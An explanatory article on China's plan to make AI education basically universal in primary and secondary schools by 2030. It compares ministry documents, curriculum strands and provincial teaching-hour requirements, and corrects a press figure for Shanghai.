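# China's plan to make every schoolchild AI-literate by 2030

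## The 2030 target and the schools it applies to

China's government plans for nearly all primary and secondary schools to teach their pupils about artificial intelligence (AI) by 2030. The Ministry of Education set the target in a November 2024 notice, and the central government returned to the subject in two larger plans in 2026. A Reuters investigation by Laurie Chen and Xiuyuan Ning, *Inside China's drive to build an AI-native generation* (16 November 2026), gives one of the most detailed accounts of how the work is going.

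Two Reuters reporters visited schools, interviewed more than a dozen educators, parents and experts, and reviewed more than 100 academic papers and government procurement records, along with published provincial plans. They found the effort "sweeping but uneven", with little agreement on what AI literacy means or how to teach and measure it. At a Beijing boarding school that charges $39,000 a year, pupils program humanoid robots to play football. At a rural high school in Anhui province, 4,000 pupils, most of them children of migrant workers, learn their core subjects from AI-generated lessons because the area is short of qualified teachers. "Implementation is all over the place," Ted Mo Chen of the Chinese education technology company ClassIn told Reuters. The ministry did not respond to a request for comment.

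The finding that practice varies widely looks well supported, but the evidence cannot show how many schools teach AI well. A dozen or so interviews cannot establish how common either kind of school is in a country with roughly 200,000 of them, and a school that admits foreign reporters probably has something it wants to show. The procurement records and provincial plans are stronger evidence, but they cover what officials bought or intended, which may differ from what happens in lessons.

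AI literacy means being able to understand, use and judge AI systems, though there is no single agreed definition or test. Generative AI, such as a chatbot, produces text, images, sound or video on request. Chinese officials also speak of AI general education (*tongshi jiaoyu*), meaning lessons about AI for all pupils and not only for future specialists. The 2030 target concerns lessons *about* AI, not lessons taught *with* it. The pupils in Anhui could learn all their core subjects from an AI tutor and leave school with no idea how the tutor works. Children may also ask a chatbot for help with homework at home, whether or not their school teaches them about AI. News reports tend to call all three "AI education".

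### Twelve grades and two exams

Chinese children normally spend six years in primary school, three in junior high and three in senior high. The first nine years are compulsory. The national statistics for 2025, *2025 年全国教育事业发展统计公报* (2026), give the size of each stage:

| Stage | Grades | Schools | Pupils | New pupils in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | 1–6, compulsory | 128,300 | 101.8 million | 14.6 million |
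| Junior high | 7–9, compulsory | 51,600 | 55.1 million | 18.5 million |
| Regular senior high | 10–12 | 16,100 | 30.4 million | 10.7 million |
| Secondary vocational | 10–12 | 6,741 | 11.2 million | 3.7 million |

Reuters puts the number of pupils at "almost 200 million", which fits only if vocational schools are counted. The total is 198.5 million with them and 187.3 million without. The lower figure is probably the better one for the 2030 target, because the ministry's 2024 aims referred to primary, junior high and senior high pupils. The government's later plan deals with vocational schools separately, and their task there is to modernise trade courses. Both figures will fall before the deadline, since 18.6 million children finished primary school in 2025 and only 14.6 million started it.

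The table leaves out another 42,300 "teaching points", very small primary sites whose pupils are included in the statistics but which are not counted as schools. The target of reaching nearly every school will be hardest to meet in places like these.

Two exams shape schooling across the twelve grades. Pupils take the *zhongkao* at the end of grade 9, and it governs entry to senior high school. About 17.2 million pupils finished junior high in 2025, and regular senior high schools took in 10.7 million, or about 62 for every 100 leavers. The *gaokao*, at the end of grade 12, is the college entrance exam. Universities reserve some of their places for local applicants, so a pupil's chances depend partly on where they sit it. According to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Education Experiment*, a long analysis of the policy, 85% of Shanghai's candidates won places at four-year universities in 2025, against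 32% of Anhui's. Because the exams matter so much, it is hard to find time in the school week for a subject that neither covers. So far, the regions planning to add AI literacy to entrance exams include Ningxia and Gansu.

The ministry in Beijing guides this system, while local governments run most of it and pay for it. ChinaTalk puts the local share of public education spending at about 85%, and the central government supplies the rest, mainly through transfers. A ministry plan for every school in China therefore relies mostly on local money. Poor counties have less to spend on schools even when they devote a larger share of their budgets to them. This arrangement is not about to change much. In June 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, called for a gradual move to a system in which provinces coordinate schooling and counties, working with cities, carry the main responsibility.

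### What the ministry promised in 2024

The target comes from the Ministry of Education's *Strengthening Artificial Intelligence Education in Primary and Secondary Schools* (the 2024 Notice), dated 18 November 2024 and posted on the ministry's website two weeks later. The research firm China Policy, in *AI education in elementary and secondary schools by 2030*, called it the first national-level document on the topic, though Beijing and Shanghai had already issued their own guidance.

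By 2030, the ministry wrote, China should "basically universalize AI education in primary and secondary schools", in the English translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The target comes at the end of a long sentence about planning, pilot schemes and support for poorer regions. It is for schools to provide AI education, which is not the same as every pupil becoming AI-literate. "Basically" is a common hedge in Chinese official targets and leaves room for exceptions, though the ministry did not say how many.

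English sources differ on what the adverb modifies. China Policy's summary refers to "basic AI education" and ChinaTalk to universalising "basic AI access", which suggests that the lessons will be elementary. In the Georgetown translation, the adverb qualifies how widely AI will be taught, not how advanced the lessons will be.

The rest of the 2024 Notice is almost entirely about providing AI education. The ministry told local education departments and schools to build AI into existing subjects such as information technology and science, put free materials on the national platform (the state website that gives schools lessons and teaching resources), equip laboratories, find and train teachers, and pair urban schools with rural ones. It described in one line what each age group should concentrate on, and expanded on this in its General Education Guide of May 2025. The Notice set no minimum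 number of lessons. Since a school may spread AI across several subjects and after-school activities, the text gives no clear way to tell whether a given school "has" AI education.

The ministry was far more tentative about what pupils should end up able to do. It said that officials must "explore" including AI literacy in the record that schools keep of each pupil's all-round development and in the national programme that monitors the quality of compulsory schooling. Schools must "pay attention to" improving pupils' AI literacy. Local education departments have a firmer duty to include the implementation of AI education in their quality assessments and regularly evaluate each school's work. Inspectors can do that by checking timetables, rooms and staff lists, without questioning any pupils.

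The ministry promised that AI teaching would be available, but not that each child would reach a known level of skill. If every school in China runs a short AI unit in its information technology course in 2030, the ministry will have met its 2024 target in full, even if half the pupils still cannot explain why a chatbot sometimes gives false answers. Conversely, a girl in a mountain village who taught herself to build and check AI programs would be AI-literate by any definition, but her school would not meet the target if it offered no AI lessons.

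It is reasonable for a government to start by providing lessons, because children need them in order to learn and officials can count them long before anyone has agreed on a test. But China has had a bad experience with programmes that stopped at provision. According to ChinaTalk, central and local governments spent nearly 2 billion yuan in the early 2000s on DVD players, satellite receivers and internet connections for rural pilot schools, but left the schools to pay for training and upkeep. Officials met their performance targets, and much of the equipment then fell into disuse.

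### Whether the 2026 plans go further

A target for pupils could have come later, and there were two obvious occasions for it.

The first was the Ministry of Education's *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026), which the ministry issued on 2 April 2026 with the government's planning commission, its industry and science ministries and the National Data Administration. The plan is much broader than the 2024 Notice, covering universities, scientific research, exam marking and campus security. Much of it concerns teaching with AI. The five bodies set two goals for 2030 that relate to AI literacy. One is an AI education system covering all stages of schooling, alongside general AI education for the whole of society. The other is a "long-term mechanism for cultivating AI literacy among all people".

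The 2030 goal here mentions literacy and covers the entire population, but it only requires the mechanism to exist by then. A country could provide courses, websites and training schemes for everyone, and many people could still learn little from them. The five bodies also asked for somewhat more provision in schools than had been asked for in 2024. They want AI courses offered "fully, in sufficient quantity, and with high quality", and localities to specify the content and the class hours (timetabled lessons, usually of 40 to 45 minutes) for each stage. They name better AI literacy among pupils as a purpose, but don't set a level for pupils to reach or the share who should reach it.

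The plan commits the government to defining the AI literacy teachers should have, and encourages localities and schools to run large-scale assessments of teachers against that standard. It doesn't ask for a measured level of skill from pupils, although officials evidently knew how to ask for one.

The second occasion was the State Council's five-year plan for education, *教育发展“十五五”规划* (2026), dated 22 June 2026 and covering the years to 2030. Under the fifth of its 23 tasks, on pupils' abilities, one sentence calls for promoting AI education at all stages of schooling, raising pupils' AI literacy and strengthening their ability to pose and solve problems. A later passage endorses the "AI + Education" programme. The English summary from Xinhua, the official news agency, *China pledges to build strong educational system in 15th Five-Year Plan period* (2026), does not mention AI literacy.

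The State Council set numerical targets elsewhere. Pupils are to have at least two hours of physical activity a day, leading universities are to admit at least 100,000 more undergraduates, and public spending on education is to stay above 4% of GDP. The task just before the one on AI includes an attainment goal, which is for every pupil to master at least one sporting skill. The goal for AI literacy is only to "raise" it, with no baseline or target level. The ministry must now build a system to monitor the plan's implementation, which could still include an indicator for pupils' AI literacy. A province could also set its own. As of June 2026, neither of the national plans that followed the 2024 Notice contained such an indicator.

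### How the headline got ahead of the documents

Chen and Ning wrote that "Beijing wants AI literacy to be universal among schoolchildren" by 2030. The Business Times reprinted their report as *Inside China's drive to build an AI-native generation* (2026), with a subheading that used almost the same words. In *China wants every pupil AI-literate by 2030, a Reuters investigation finds*, Stan (2026) wrote for the technology site The Next Web that China wants "every schoolchild" to be literate in AI by that year.

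Compared with the 2024 sentence, this wording replaces "education" with "literacy" and schools with individual children, and it drops "basically". Translation may explain part of the change. At the press conference on the April plan, a ministry official, Zhou Dawang, spoke of building "a general AI literacy system" for all stages of education, as translated in China Daily's *China aims to build an AI literacy system* (2026). The Georgetown translators, working from the plan itself, wrote "AI education system" and "general education system" in what seems to be the corresponding passage. A reader who saw only the newspaper version could reasonably conclude that Beijing had promised literacy.

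The headline does have some basis. The State Council wants pupils' AI literacy to rise over the years to 2030, and the five bodies want AI literacy cultivated among everyone. Combining those two aims with the 2024 deadline produces something close to the Reuters sentence. That sentence is a reasonable description of what the government hopes for, but it greatly overstates what the government has committed to and could be held to in 2030.

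### What force the documents have

None of the three is a law passed by the legislature. The 2024 Notice is an instruction from the ministry's general office to provincial education departments and the universities the ministry oversees. Those departments have to act on it, but the ministry attached no penalty, no central funding and no milestones before 2030. Local governments "must increase investment", and schools must find the basic funding in their own budgets.

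The April 2026 plan has more official backing, since five central bodies signed it and the planning commission committed to supporting projects that qualify. The Ministry of Education's *“人工智能+教育”行动计划* (2026) is also listed by the government as a notice, and it leaves localities and schools to write implementation plans that suit their circumstances. The five-year plan ranks highest, and the State Council addressed it to every provincial government and every ministry, but it is the vaguest of the three on this subject. The only dated target specific to AI lessons in schools is in the lowest-ranking document.

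In practice, the instruction gets its force from local officials' career incentives and from what provinces do with it. Reuters counted binding plans in nearly half of China's provinces and municipalities, and some of these plans set teaching hours. ChinaTalk is sceptical about how effectively such signals reach localities, though it was writing about a different text, the ministry's May 2025 white paper on AI in education. It points out that white papers show schools what the leadership would like but don't regulate anything, fund anything or define success, so localities can later choose a measure of success that flatters them. The 2024 Notice is stronger because it contains orders, but it doesn't define success either, so an official who has to report in 2030 that AI education is "basically universal" will have a lot of say in what the phrase means.

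### Where the idea came from and what it is for

The plan to teach AI in schools is older than today's popular chatbots. In July 2017, the State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) aimed to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. In a passage on popular science, it called for AI-related courses in primary and secondary schools and a gradual spread of programming lessons, but it set no date for either. Seven years later, the Ministry of Education set a target of 2030 for schools, the same year as the 2017 plan's final goal. By January 2026, the ministry's priorities for the year included spreading general AI education faster at all stages of education (Deng, *2026,这些教育工作关乎你我*, 2026).

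The reasons officials give have changed little since 2017, when the State Council called AI "a new engine of economic development" and complained that China had far too few first-rate AI specialists. In 2024 the ministry wrote of finding young people with the potential to innovate and building a "talent reserve" for "new quality productive forces", the leadership's term for growth from advanced technology. Xinhua's *China moves to bring AI into classrooms as it accelerates digital push* (2026) linked the April plan to adapting the economy to a digital future. People outside the ministries give similar reasons. Michigan Public (2026) quoted an interviewee named Wang, who said the lessons prepare children for life and also make the country more competitive "by securing a future pool of skilled professionals".

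Reuters also cites rivalry with the United States. That is a fair reading of the politics, though neither of the school documents, the 2024 Notice and the April plan, names the United States. The nearest official statement is from 2017, when the State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and said major developed countries were trying to seize the lead. The 2026 five-year plan expresses the same ambition in more outward-looking terms, listing AI education among the fields in which China will offer other countries its own standards and solutions.

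ChinaTalk suggests that the plan also has a domestic motive, because better schools are popular. The anthropologist Andrew Kipnis told the publication that education reform is "a way of keeping people happy", since parents who see some hope of university for their child have a stake in the system. That motive probably explains the enthusiasm for smart classrooms, which parents can see, better than it explains a unit on how algorithms work.

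The official reasons do not all call for the same kind of schooling. A country can build a reserve of gifted AI researchers by finding a small number of able children early and teaching them very well, and the 2024 Notice provides for AI festivals, exhibitions of pupils' work and a talent scheme for secondary pupils. Making the whole workforce comfortable with AI requires attention to average and below-average pupils in ordinary counties. Liu Wei, the headmaster of the Beijing boarding school, told Chen and Ning that only a small minority of his pupils would become AI scientists or engineers, and that he wanted the others to use AI as an everyday tool for learning and creating. His school has the resources to do both. In a county with few qualified teachers, officials may well have to choose, and the national documents do not set a priority.

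## What pupils are meant to learn at each age

In 2024 the Ministry of Education described only briefly what each age group should do. The youngest children would experience AI in class, and the oldest would create projects with it. On 12 May 2025 the ministry's Basic Education Teaching Guidance Committee released a fuller version, the General Education Guide. According to China Policy's summary, *AI education guidance in elementary and secondary schools*, primary schools should build interest and basic understanding, junior high schools should teach technical principles and simple applications, and senior high schools should develop systematic thinking and innovation.

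On 17 November 2026, the ministry's general office sent provincial education departments a second document on the subject, an AI literacy framework for pupils (the 2026 Framework). *Inside China's drive to build an AI-native generation* appeared in The Business Times just a day earlier, so the Framework is unlikely to be a response to it. In its covering notice, the ministry instructs local authorities to base courses, teaching, materials, staffing and assessment on the Framework.

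In an interview published by Jiao (2026) in China Education News, a ministry official gave as reasons that local authorities faced unclear literacy goals and stage requirements and had no basis for teaching. The Guide had been out for eighteen months by then and should have settled all of this, so the official came close to admitting that it hadn't. Neither the official nor the notice mentioned the Guide, which leaves its status uncertain. But the two documents share the same three stages and four strands, so a school that has followed the Guide probably has little to change.

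### The four strands

The strands are knowledge, skills, thinking and values. The table below follows the grid of the Guide's aims in the Australian Department of Education's *China's approach to AI Education in Schools (Year 1-12)* (2025), except for the cell for values at primary level, which comes from the 2026 Framework.

| Strand | Primary (grades 1–6) | Junior high (grades 7–9) | Senior high (grades 10–12) |
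|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Meet basic ideas through smart devices, speech recognition and image recognition. *Example: watch a program label a face "happy".* | Learn the basics of machine learning and how data and algorithms interact. *Example: see how a network tells a handwritten 7 from a 2.* | Understand generative AI and its effects on society, including smart cities and national security. *Example: ask what a city gains and risks when AI controls its traffic lights.* |
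| Skills | Use simple tools and visual programming, and practise handling data. *Example: sort animal photos to train a ready-made classifier.* | Apply AI to real problems and build simple agents. *Example: build a helper that answers questions about the school library.* | Build simple models and combine subjects. *Example: write a program that checks pupils in by face.* |
| Thinking | Reason logically, break tasks into steps, compare AI with people. *Example: work out why an image generator drew "Kitty" as a cat.* | Analyse a need, choose a suitable technology, evaluate the result. *Example: decide whether sorting canteen waste needs a camera or just a better sign.* | Connect technical principles, system design and social effects. *Example: trace how lopsided training data leads to unfair decisions.* |
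| Values | Know that AI can help but cannot replace human thinking and choice. *Example: give a reason for rejecting an AI suggestion.* | Recognise AI's strategic value and judge risks such as misinformation. *Example: check a chatbot's account of a battle against the textbook.* | Examine "AI sovereignty" and weigh innovation against ethical risks. *Example: debate whether hospitals should depend on a foreign model.* |

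The examples about faces, handwriting, Kitty and checking in come from real lessons in Beijing, Shenzhen and Shenyang. The other eight are hypothetical.

The primary values cell needed replacing because the Australian Department of Education gives almost the same text there as for junior high, with both cells mentioning AI's strategic role and the risk of misinformation from generative AI. This is probably a copying error. The rest of the primary column is about simple tools and first impressions, and it would be odd to ask seven-year-olds to "deepen" an ethical understanding that no earlier stage had begun. A Xinhua summary of the Guide, republished by the World Internet Conference (2025), also mentions misinformation only at junior high. *China issues guidelines to promote AI education in primary and secondary schools* (People's Daily, 2025) describes the system as "spiraling", meaning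 that pupils return to the same themes at greater depth. That could explain some overlap, but the primary wording should then be simpler than the junior high wording, and it isn't.

In the 2026 Framework, the ministry moved values from last place to first and divided the four strands into 12 indicators, which Tang and Liu (2026) listed in the newspaper Guangming Daily. Values and knowledge have two indicators each, while skills and thinking have four each, so most of the Framework is about what pupils do with AI and less of it is about how AI works. The four skills follow the order of a task: define the problem and break it down, give the AI clear instructions, check its output, then review and improve the work. The official who spoke to Jiao said the designers wanted to avoid reducing AI literacy to memorising knowledge and operating tools.

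### From trying AI to building it

Primary pupils learn a little technical content, guided by a teacher. According to the Framework's wording, as reported by Su (2026) for the news outlet Cover News, they should recognise common forms of AI, know that it has to learn from data before it can do a particular task, and get a first idea of its strengths and limits. A pupil might speak to a device, see the words appear on a screen, and then find out what happens when two people talk at once.

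Junior high pupils learn how people collect data, use it to train a model, give the model new cases, and measure how often it is right. They also learn about supervised learning, in which the training examples come with the correct answers. In a Shenzhen classroom that China Daily (2025) described, a 14-year-old adjusted the parameters of a neural network, a model made of many connected calculating units. The class learned that such a model recognises a 7 by its vertical line and horizontal stroke.

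That explanation is handy but a little misleading. The network learns by adjusting its internal numbers over many labelled examples, not from a rule about strokes, and it may end up relying on features that no person would choose. A pupil who misses this has learned how an older kind of program works, in which people write the rules. The difference will later help pupils understand why even the people who built a model can struggle to explain a particular answer.

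At senior high, pupils build simple models and study how generative AI works. The official told Jiao that this order follows children's cognitive development, from experience to understanding and then to complex tasks. The order makes sense for teaching the technology, but it fits less well with the age at which children start using it.

The stage boundaries are also not quite settled. In April 2026 teachers received a call for model AI lessons, *教AI案例征集指南* (2026), and entries could go on to the national platform. The call groups upper primary with junior high as the stage for understanding and applying AI, whereas the Framework places a ten-year-old in the earlier stage of experiencing it.

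### Faces and expressions at three ages

Beijing's AI lessons teach pupils to understand and apply AI, and also cover ethics and social responsibility. The city published a work plan in March 2025 and a trial curriculum outline in June, then started the lessons that autumn in more than 1,400 schools. *Cultivating Future-Oriented Innovative Talent* (Wu, 2025) puts the number of pupils at 1.83 million.

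Huang and Li (2025) visited classes for the People's Daily. At the primary division of Ritan Middle School, fifth-graders made faces at a camera while software identified "happy", "surprised" and "angry". Their teacher also guided them in using AI safely. The camera exercise is a good first lesson because the children supply the data and see the result at once. More importantly, the teacher could use it to show that the software only matches the shape of a face to a label, since the children who scowled weren't angry. Many adults don't understand this about machine "emotion recognition". Huang and Li don't say whether the class covered it.

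Beijing's junior high lessons are described only in general terms: pupils try training a model and use generative AI tools in their studies and daily life. A class applying the Framework's steps to faces might take 150 photographs of its own members and label each with an expression. It would train a model on 120 of them and keep 30 for a test. Suppose the model got 27 of those 30 right (90%), but only 18 of 30 (60%) from the class next door, where more children wear glasses. The pupils would then have a good reason to ask what was in their training data, and they could test whether glasses were the problem by adding more pictures of children wearing them.

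Ritan's senior high pupils first learn the principles of image-recognition algorithms, then try to write programs such as a face check-in. Unlike a program that sorts expressions, a face check-in has to identify the person. A typical system compares the new face with stored ones and accepts a match if the similarity passes a set threshold. Raising the threshold lets fewer people check in as somebody else but causes the program to wrongly reject more pupils, so those writing the program have to decide which mistake is worse.

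They could also ask whether a school should collect face data at all when a teacher can call a register. Wang Yuying, a teacher at the school, told Huang and Li that pupils' programs might be used on the real campus, so the question is practical. The article mentions safe use in the primary lesson but doesn't mention privacy or consent in the senior high one. Because it is a short newspaper piece, the omission is only weak evidence about what the teacher covered.

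Beijing supports these lessons with a first batch of 160 sets of materials, each with a video of about 15 minutes, a teaching guide and a task sheet. Teachers can use them to prepare or run a class, and pupils can study them alone. Spread evenly over twelve grades, the sets provide about 13 a year for each grade, more than enough for the city's minimum of eight class hours. A video fills roughly a third of a lesson, so most of the learning depends on what the class does with the task sheet. The sets help schools that have no specialist, but they also make it easy for a teacher to do little more than play the video and count the hour as taught.

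### Finding room in the timetable

Beijing's schools may teach AI as a separate course or within information technology, science, general technology, practical activities or labour education. Zeng (2026) reported in the People's Daily that Gansu's plan places AI within similar existing subjects. Tianjin has created a course called Fundamentals of Artificial Intelligence.

Data, algorithms and programming fit naturally into information technology classes, and in Beijing's Dongcheng district information technology teachers make up most of the AI teaching staff. But every AI lesson in those classes takes time from the rest of computing. Science lessons suit the junior high material on testing a model, since pupils already know how to compare a prediction with a result. But a science teacher with a full syllabus may well show one application and go no further.

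Practical activities let pupils spend several weeks on one problem, as the designers' emphasis on projects requires. But a group can finish an impressive project with a ready-made tool and never learn how the tool works. Labour education, where pupils learn practical work, is well suited to discussing automation and jobs but not to explaining how to train a network.

AI is also used in lessons on other subjects, where teaching with AI is easily confused with teaching about it. At a primary school in Beijing's Pinggu district, pupils typed sentences about a naughty kitten from their textbook into a program that turned them into pictures. In Shenyang, a teacher had pupils generate portraits of Zhuge Liang, the strategist in *The Romance of the Three Kingdoms*, and said that having to discuss his clothes and setting helped them understand him better. Both lessons used AI to teach literature.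 An English lesson in Shenyang also taught pupils about AI, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). When an image generator turned a character named Kitty into a cat, the teacher, Lu Yuxiao, stopped to explain the limits of machine understanding. This took a few minutes and needed no extra equipment or timetable slot, but it depended on the generator making a useful mistake and on the teacher knowing how to use it.

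After-school sessions can go into the most depth, because the pupils who come are usually keen and nobody has to finish a chapter, but they don't reach everyone. The Guangzhou education bureau treats them as a supplement in *关于深化广州市中小学人工智能与教育融合创新的若干措施（2025-2027年）*. It takes hours from several subjects for compulsory AI lessons and encourages schools to add at least one AI course or activity each term, after school or off campus, if they can.

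A separate course is the safest way to teach a curriculum that builds in stages. If five subjects share the content, a pupil may hear three times that AI learns from data and never learn how people test AI systems. Guangzhou is trying to prevent this with a cross-subject guide for the compulsory grades. A separate course, however, needs its own teacher and hours taken from elsewhere in the school week.

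### Misinformation, privacy and dependence

The official told Jiao that under the Framework, pupils should consider false information, unequal access, the digital divide, and AI's use of resources and harm to the environment, and should avoid both blind faith in technology and fear of it. Under the values strand, pupils also consider effects on future generations.

The main problem with teaching pupils about misinformation is timing. Pupils are meant to judge whether AI output is true and suitable, using what they have learned, factual evidence and their values. But the Framework leaves how generative AI works until senior high, and more than a third of pupils do not go on to a regular senior high school. Guangzhou is only exploring AI lessons for its vocational schools. Tang and Liu report that more than 60% of the roughly 8,500 primary and secondary pupils that the China Youth and Children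 Research Center surveyed in 2025 had already used AI.

It would help a 13-year-old to know that a chatbot generates plausible text and can sound just as confident when it is wrong. Teaching this takes one lesson and no advanced mathematics, so it could come several years earlier. Primary pupils do learn that AI has limits, and a defender of the sequence could rightly point out that nobody needs to understand a language model to look something up in a textbook. But children often ask a chatbot about things they don't know, and then their own knowledge is least useful for checking the answer.

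Privacy fits the junior high material better. In one unit, pupils learn how people collect training data and that doing so can expose personal information. They should also respect other people's privacy, dignity and intellectual property. The organisers of the 2026 call for model lessons listed face and emotion recognition among the possible topics and told teachers not to film pupils from the front. Explaining that filming rule to the class would be a useful privacy lesson.

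Teachers and parents seem to worry most that pupils will become dependent on AI. Tang and Liu begin their article with pupils who hand in well-organised, nicely phrased holiday essays but write poorly in a closed-book exam. Cai Ke, a professor at Minzu University of China, told them that a ban would lead pupils to hide such use. He thinks the Framework offers schools better questions: how far a pupil may use AI, who makes the judgement, and how to record the process. Tsinghua University's computer science department has gone further and made "cognitive autonomy" the central aim of the AI curriculum it proposed in September 2026, according to AI光影社's *清华AIGE红皮书解读（8）* (2026).

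Under the Framework, primary pupils should not blindly follow or rely on AI, and older pupils should leave key decisions to people. These are good principles, but teachers still need exercises to put them into practice. Pupils could, for example, write a paragraph alone, improve it with AI, and a week later explain each change without looking at the screen. Without such exercises, pupils can easily learn to recite the principles while still using a chatbot to write their essays.

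The topic list in *教AI案例征集指南* gives some idea of the balance between technology and ethics. Of its 25 topics, 13 concern how to build AI systems, including backpropagation (the method for adjusting a network after an error) and the mathematics of product recommendations. Three are listed under ethics, but one of those is about future technology such as brain–computer interfaces. By comparison, UNESCO made ethics one of the four dimensions of its framework for students, according to *中小学如何开好人工智能课程* (Mu, Xie and Hu, 2026).

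The ethics entries are broad and include algorithmic bias, responsibility for harm, job losses, technological dependence and public participation in governing AI. They don't mention AI companions, deepfakes, state surveillance, censorship or the possibility that people could lose control of advanced systems. The organisers offered the list as examples, so a teacher could add any of these. But the scoring gives little reward for doing so, since lesson content counts for 10 points out of 100, the same as filming quality.

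### AI as a national project

Political content begins in junior high, where pupils learn to recognise AI's strategic value. In senior high they study generative AI in connection with national security and examine "AI sovereignty", which usually means a country's ability to build and control its own AI without depending on foreign suppliers. A Beijing education official told Huang and Li that early AI lessons would help build the kind of talent reserve the ministry wrote about in 2024.

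AI sovereignty is a reasonable thing to teach 17-year-olds. Governments worry about relying on foreign chips and models, and a class could learn a good deal by working out what independence costs and who pays for it. The topic also sits next to the task of weighing innovation against ethical risk in the Guide's grid, which suggests that the designers want some discussion.

Classes may not be able to discuss sovereignty freely. In the 2026 call for model lessons, the marking criteria for teaching goals begin with moral education and the "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list of civic virtues. Teachers must use vetted domestic AI platforms or build their own, preferably with open-source tools, and an error of "political principle" disqualifies the entry. These rules apply only to the competition, but the organisers may recommend entries for the national platform, where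 teachers across the country look for lessons to copy. A teacher who wants a lesson to appear there therefore has reason to keep a debate on sovereignty fairly tame.

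## How provinces set teaching hours

The national documents describe what pupils should learn about AI but not how many lessons they should get. The April 2026 plan left that to local governments, and several provinces and cities had already set their own requirements. A requirement normally passes from the ministry to a provincial education department, then to a city, district or county, and finally to a school, which has to fit the lessons into its timetable. Beijing and Shanghai are cities that rank as provinces, while Hangzhou and Guangzhou are under provincial governments and can add to what their province requires.

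Provinces don't always wait for the ministry before setting hours. Shanghai's education commission set its hours in *上海市推进实施人工智能赋能基础教育高质量发展的行动方案（2024-2026年）* (2024), dated 23 September, eight weeks before the ministry's 2024 Notice. The commission sent the plan to all districts and told them to carry it out. Putuo district's education bureau passed it on to its schools that November in *普陀区推进人工智能赋能教育的实施方案（2024-2026年）* (2024).

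In July 2026 the education college in another district, Minhang, issued a tender for a company to revise the district's lessons. *“人工智能基础”课程资源与活动（2026 年）* (2026) covered lesson plans, slides and worksheets for grade 4 in 82 schools and grade 7 in 68. Bids closed on 11 August, and the winner had to deliver material for the first 15 class hours by the end of the month.

### What "binding" means

Nearly half of China's provinces and municipalities have "binding" plans, according to the Reuters report *Inside China's drive to build an AI-native generation*. If Reuters counted all 31 provincial-level governments on the mainland, that is 14 or 15. These plans are administrative orders from one office to the offices below it, not laws that a parent could enforce in court.

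Shanghai's commission told districts to include AI teaching in school inspections and evaluation indicators, and said city and district officials would regularly monitor how schools deliver the course. Teachers who make an outstanding contribution get favourable treatment in promotion reviews. The commission set no penalty for schools that teach fewer lessons than required.

Jiangsu, a wealthy coastal province north of Shanghai, put pressure on its officials more openly. On 18 August 2026, Fu Zhuyu, deputy head of the provincial education department, told localities to treat the AI course as a "hard task" and make sure that every school started it that autumn (Xu 2026, *自今年秋季学期起，江苏中小学要实现人工智能通识课全覆盖*). In practice, "binding" means that local officials must be able to tell their superiors that the lessons are happening. That gives them a strong reason both to put AI on the timetable and to report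 success whatever happens in the classroom.

A plan can also be binding without setting hours. Zeng, for example, describes Gansu's plan for 2025–2030 without mentioning a minimum number of lessons.

### The requirements compared

The table below shows the minimum teaching hours in seven places. The Beijing figure comes from Xinhua's *Beijing to introduce AI courses across primary, secondary schools* (2025), Hangzhou's from Wu, Guangdong's from the Australian Department of Education, and Jiangsu's from Ge and Li's *人工智能“校校开课、班班覆盖、人人学习”在江苏成为常态* (2026). The figures for Guangzhou and Shanghai come from the cities' own texts.

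The totals assume that a pupil spends all twelve grades under the current rule in a school that teaches exactly the minimum. They also assume a 40-week school year, as in Shanghai's 2026–27 calendar, so one lesson every two weeks comes to 20 a year.

| Place | Minimum class hours | Grades covered | Start or period | Total over twelve grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 8 a year | 1–12 | September 2025 | 96 |
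| Hangzhou | 10 a year | 1–12 | Autumn 2025 | 120 |
| Guangdong | 6 a year in grades 1–4, 10 a year in grades 5–9, one every two weeks in grades 10–11 | 1–11 | Announced April 2025 | 114 |
| Guangzhou | 3 a term in grades 1–2, one every two weeks in grades 3–8 | 1–8, plus one AI activity a term in grades 10–11 | 2025–2027 | 132, plus four activities |
| Shanghai | 30 a year | 4 and 7 only | Autumn 2024 | 60 |
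| Jiangsu | 8 a year in primary, 12 in junior high, 16 in senior high | 1–12 | Autumn 2026 | 132 |
| Gansu | None reported | AI within existing subjects | 2025–2030 | – |

Guangzhou is in Guangdong, but its rules differ from the province's. In grades 3 and 4, the city asks for about 20 lessons a year and the province asks for six. In grades 10 and 11, the province asks for a lesson every two weeks, while the city asks only for one project a term that uses AI across subjects. If schools must meet whichever requirement is higher, a Guangzhou pupil would get about 182 class hours, but a headteacher couldn't work that out from the city's document alone.

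The grades without set hours tend to be exam years. Guangzhou sets no hours for grade 9, when pupils sit the zhongkao, and neither the city nor Guangdong province sets any for grade 12, when they sit the gaokao. Shanghai placed its course in two grades well away from both exams. Beijing and Jiangsu set hours for the exam years too, so their rules are more complete but probably harder to enforce.

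Several of these rules will also expire before the 2030 deadline. Shanghai's plan ends in 2026, and Beijing's and Guangzhou's end in 2027. Gansu's lasts until 2030, but it is the only one with no reported hours. The cities may well renew their requirements, perhaps with more lessons, but none has yet committed to a number for 2030.

### Shanghai's 30 hours

The most impressive figure in the news reports, Shanghai's, is wrong. Reuters wrote that the city "mandates at least 30 hours of annual teaching on AI skills per grade". Stan then wrote that the requirement applied "in every grade", which would total 360 hours over a school career.

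The commission requires a local course called AI Basics in grades 4 and 7. Schools must teach it once a week, for at least 30 class hours in "each grade" (*每个年级*). The phrase refers to those two grades, though out of context it could easily be read as all twelve. For senior high, the commission asks schools to strengthen the AI content of existing technology subjects but sets no minimum, so the rule guarantees each pupil 60 class hours in total.

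Good evidence suggests that Shanghai had not extended the course between 2024 and the summer of 2026. Minhang's tender, for a contract running to July 2027, covers 30 class hours in each of the same two grades. He Li, head of the education college in Huangpu district, also described a 30-lesson course for grades 4 and 7 in *走一条有温度的人工智能教育之路* (2026). In its education plan to 2030, *上海市教育发展“十五五”规划* (2026), the city government asks schools to offer AI courses fully and well but does not specify hours.

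With this correction, Shanghai drops from far ahead of the other places to the lowest total among those that give a number. One advantage of its course is that a class that meets every week can collect data, train a model and test it while pupils still remember the last lesson. Beijing's eight lessons a year, if spread evenly, come to one every five weeks. But a Shanghai child who took the course in grade 4 in 2024–25 will not take it again until 2027–28, and AI tools will have changed a great deal by then.

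### Twelve years of lessons

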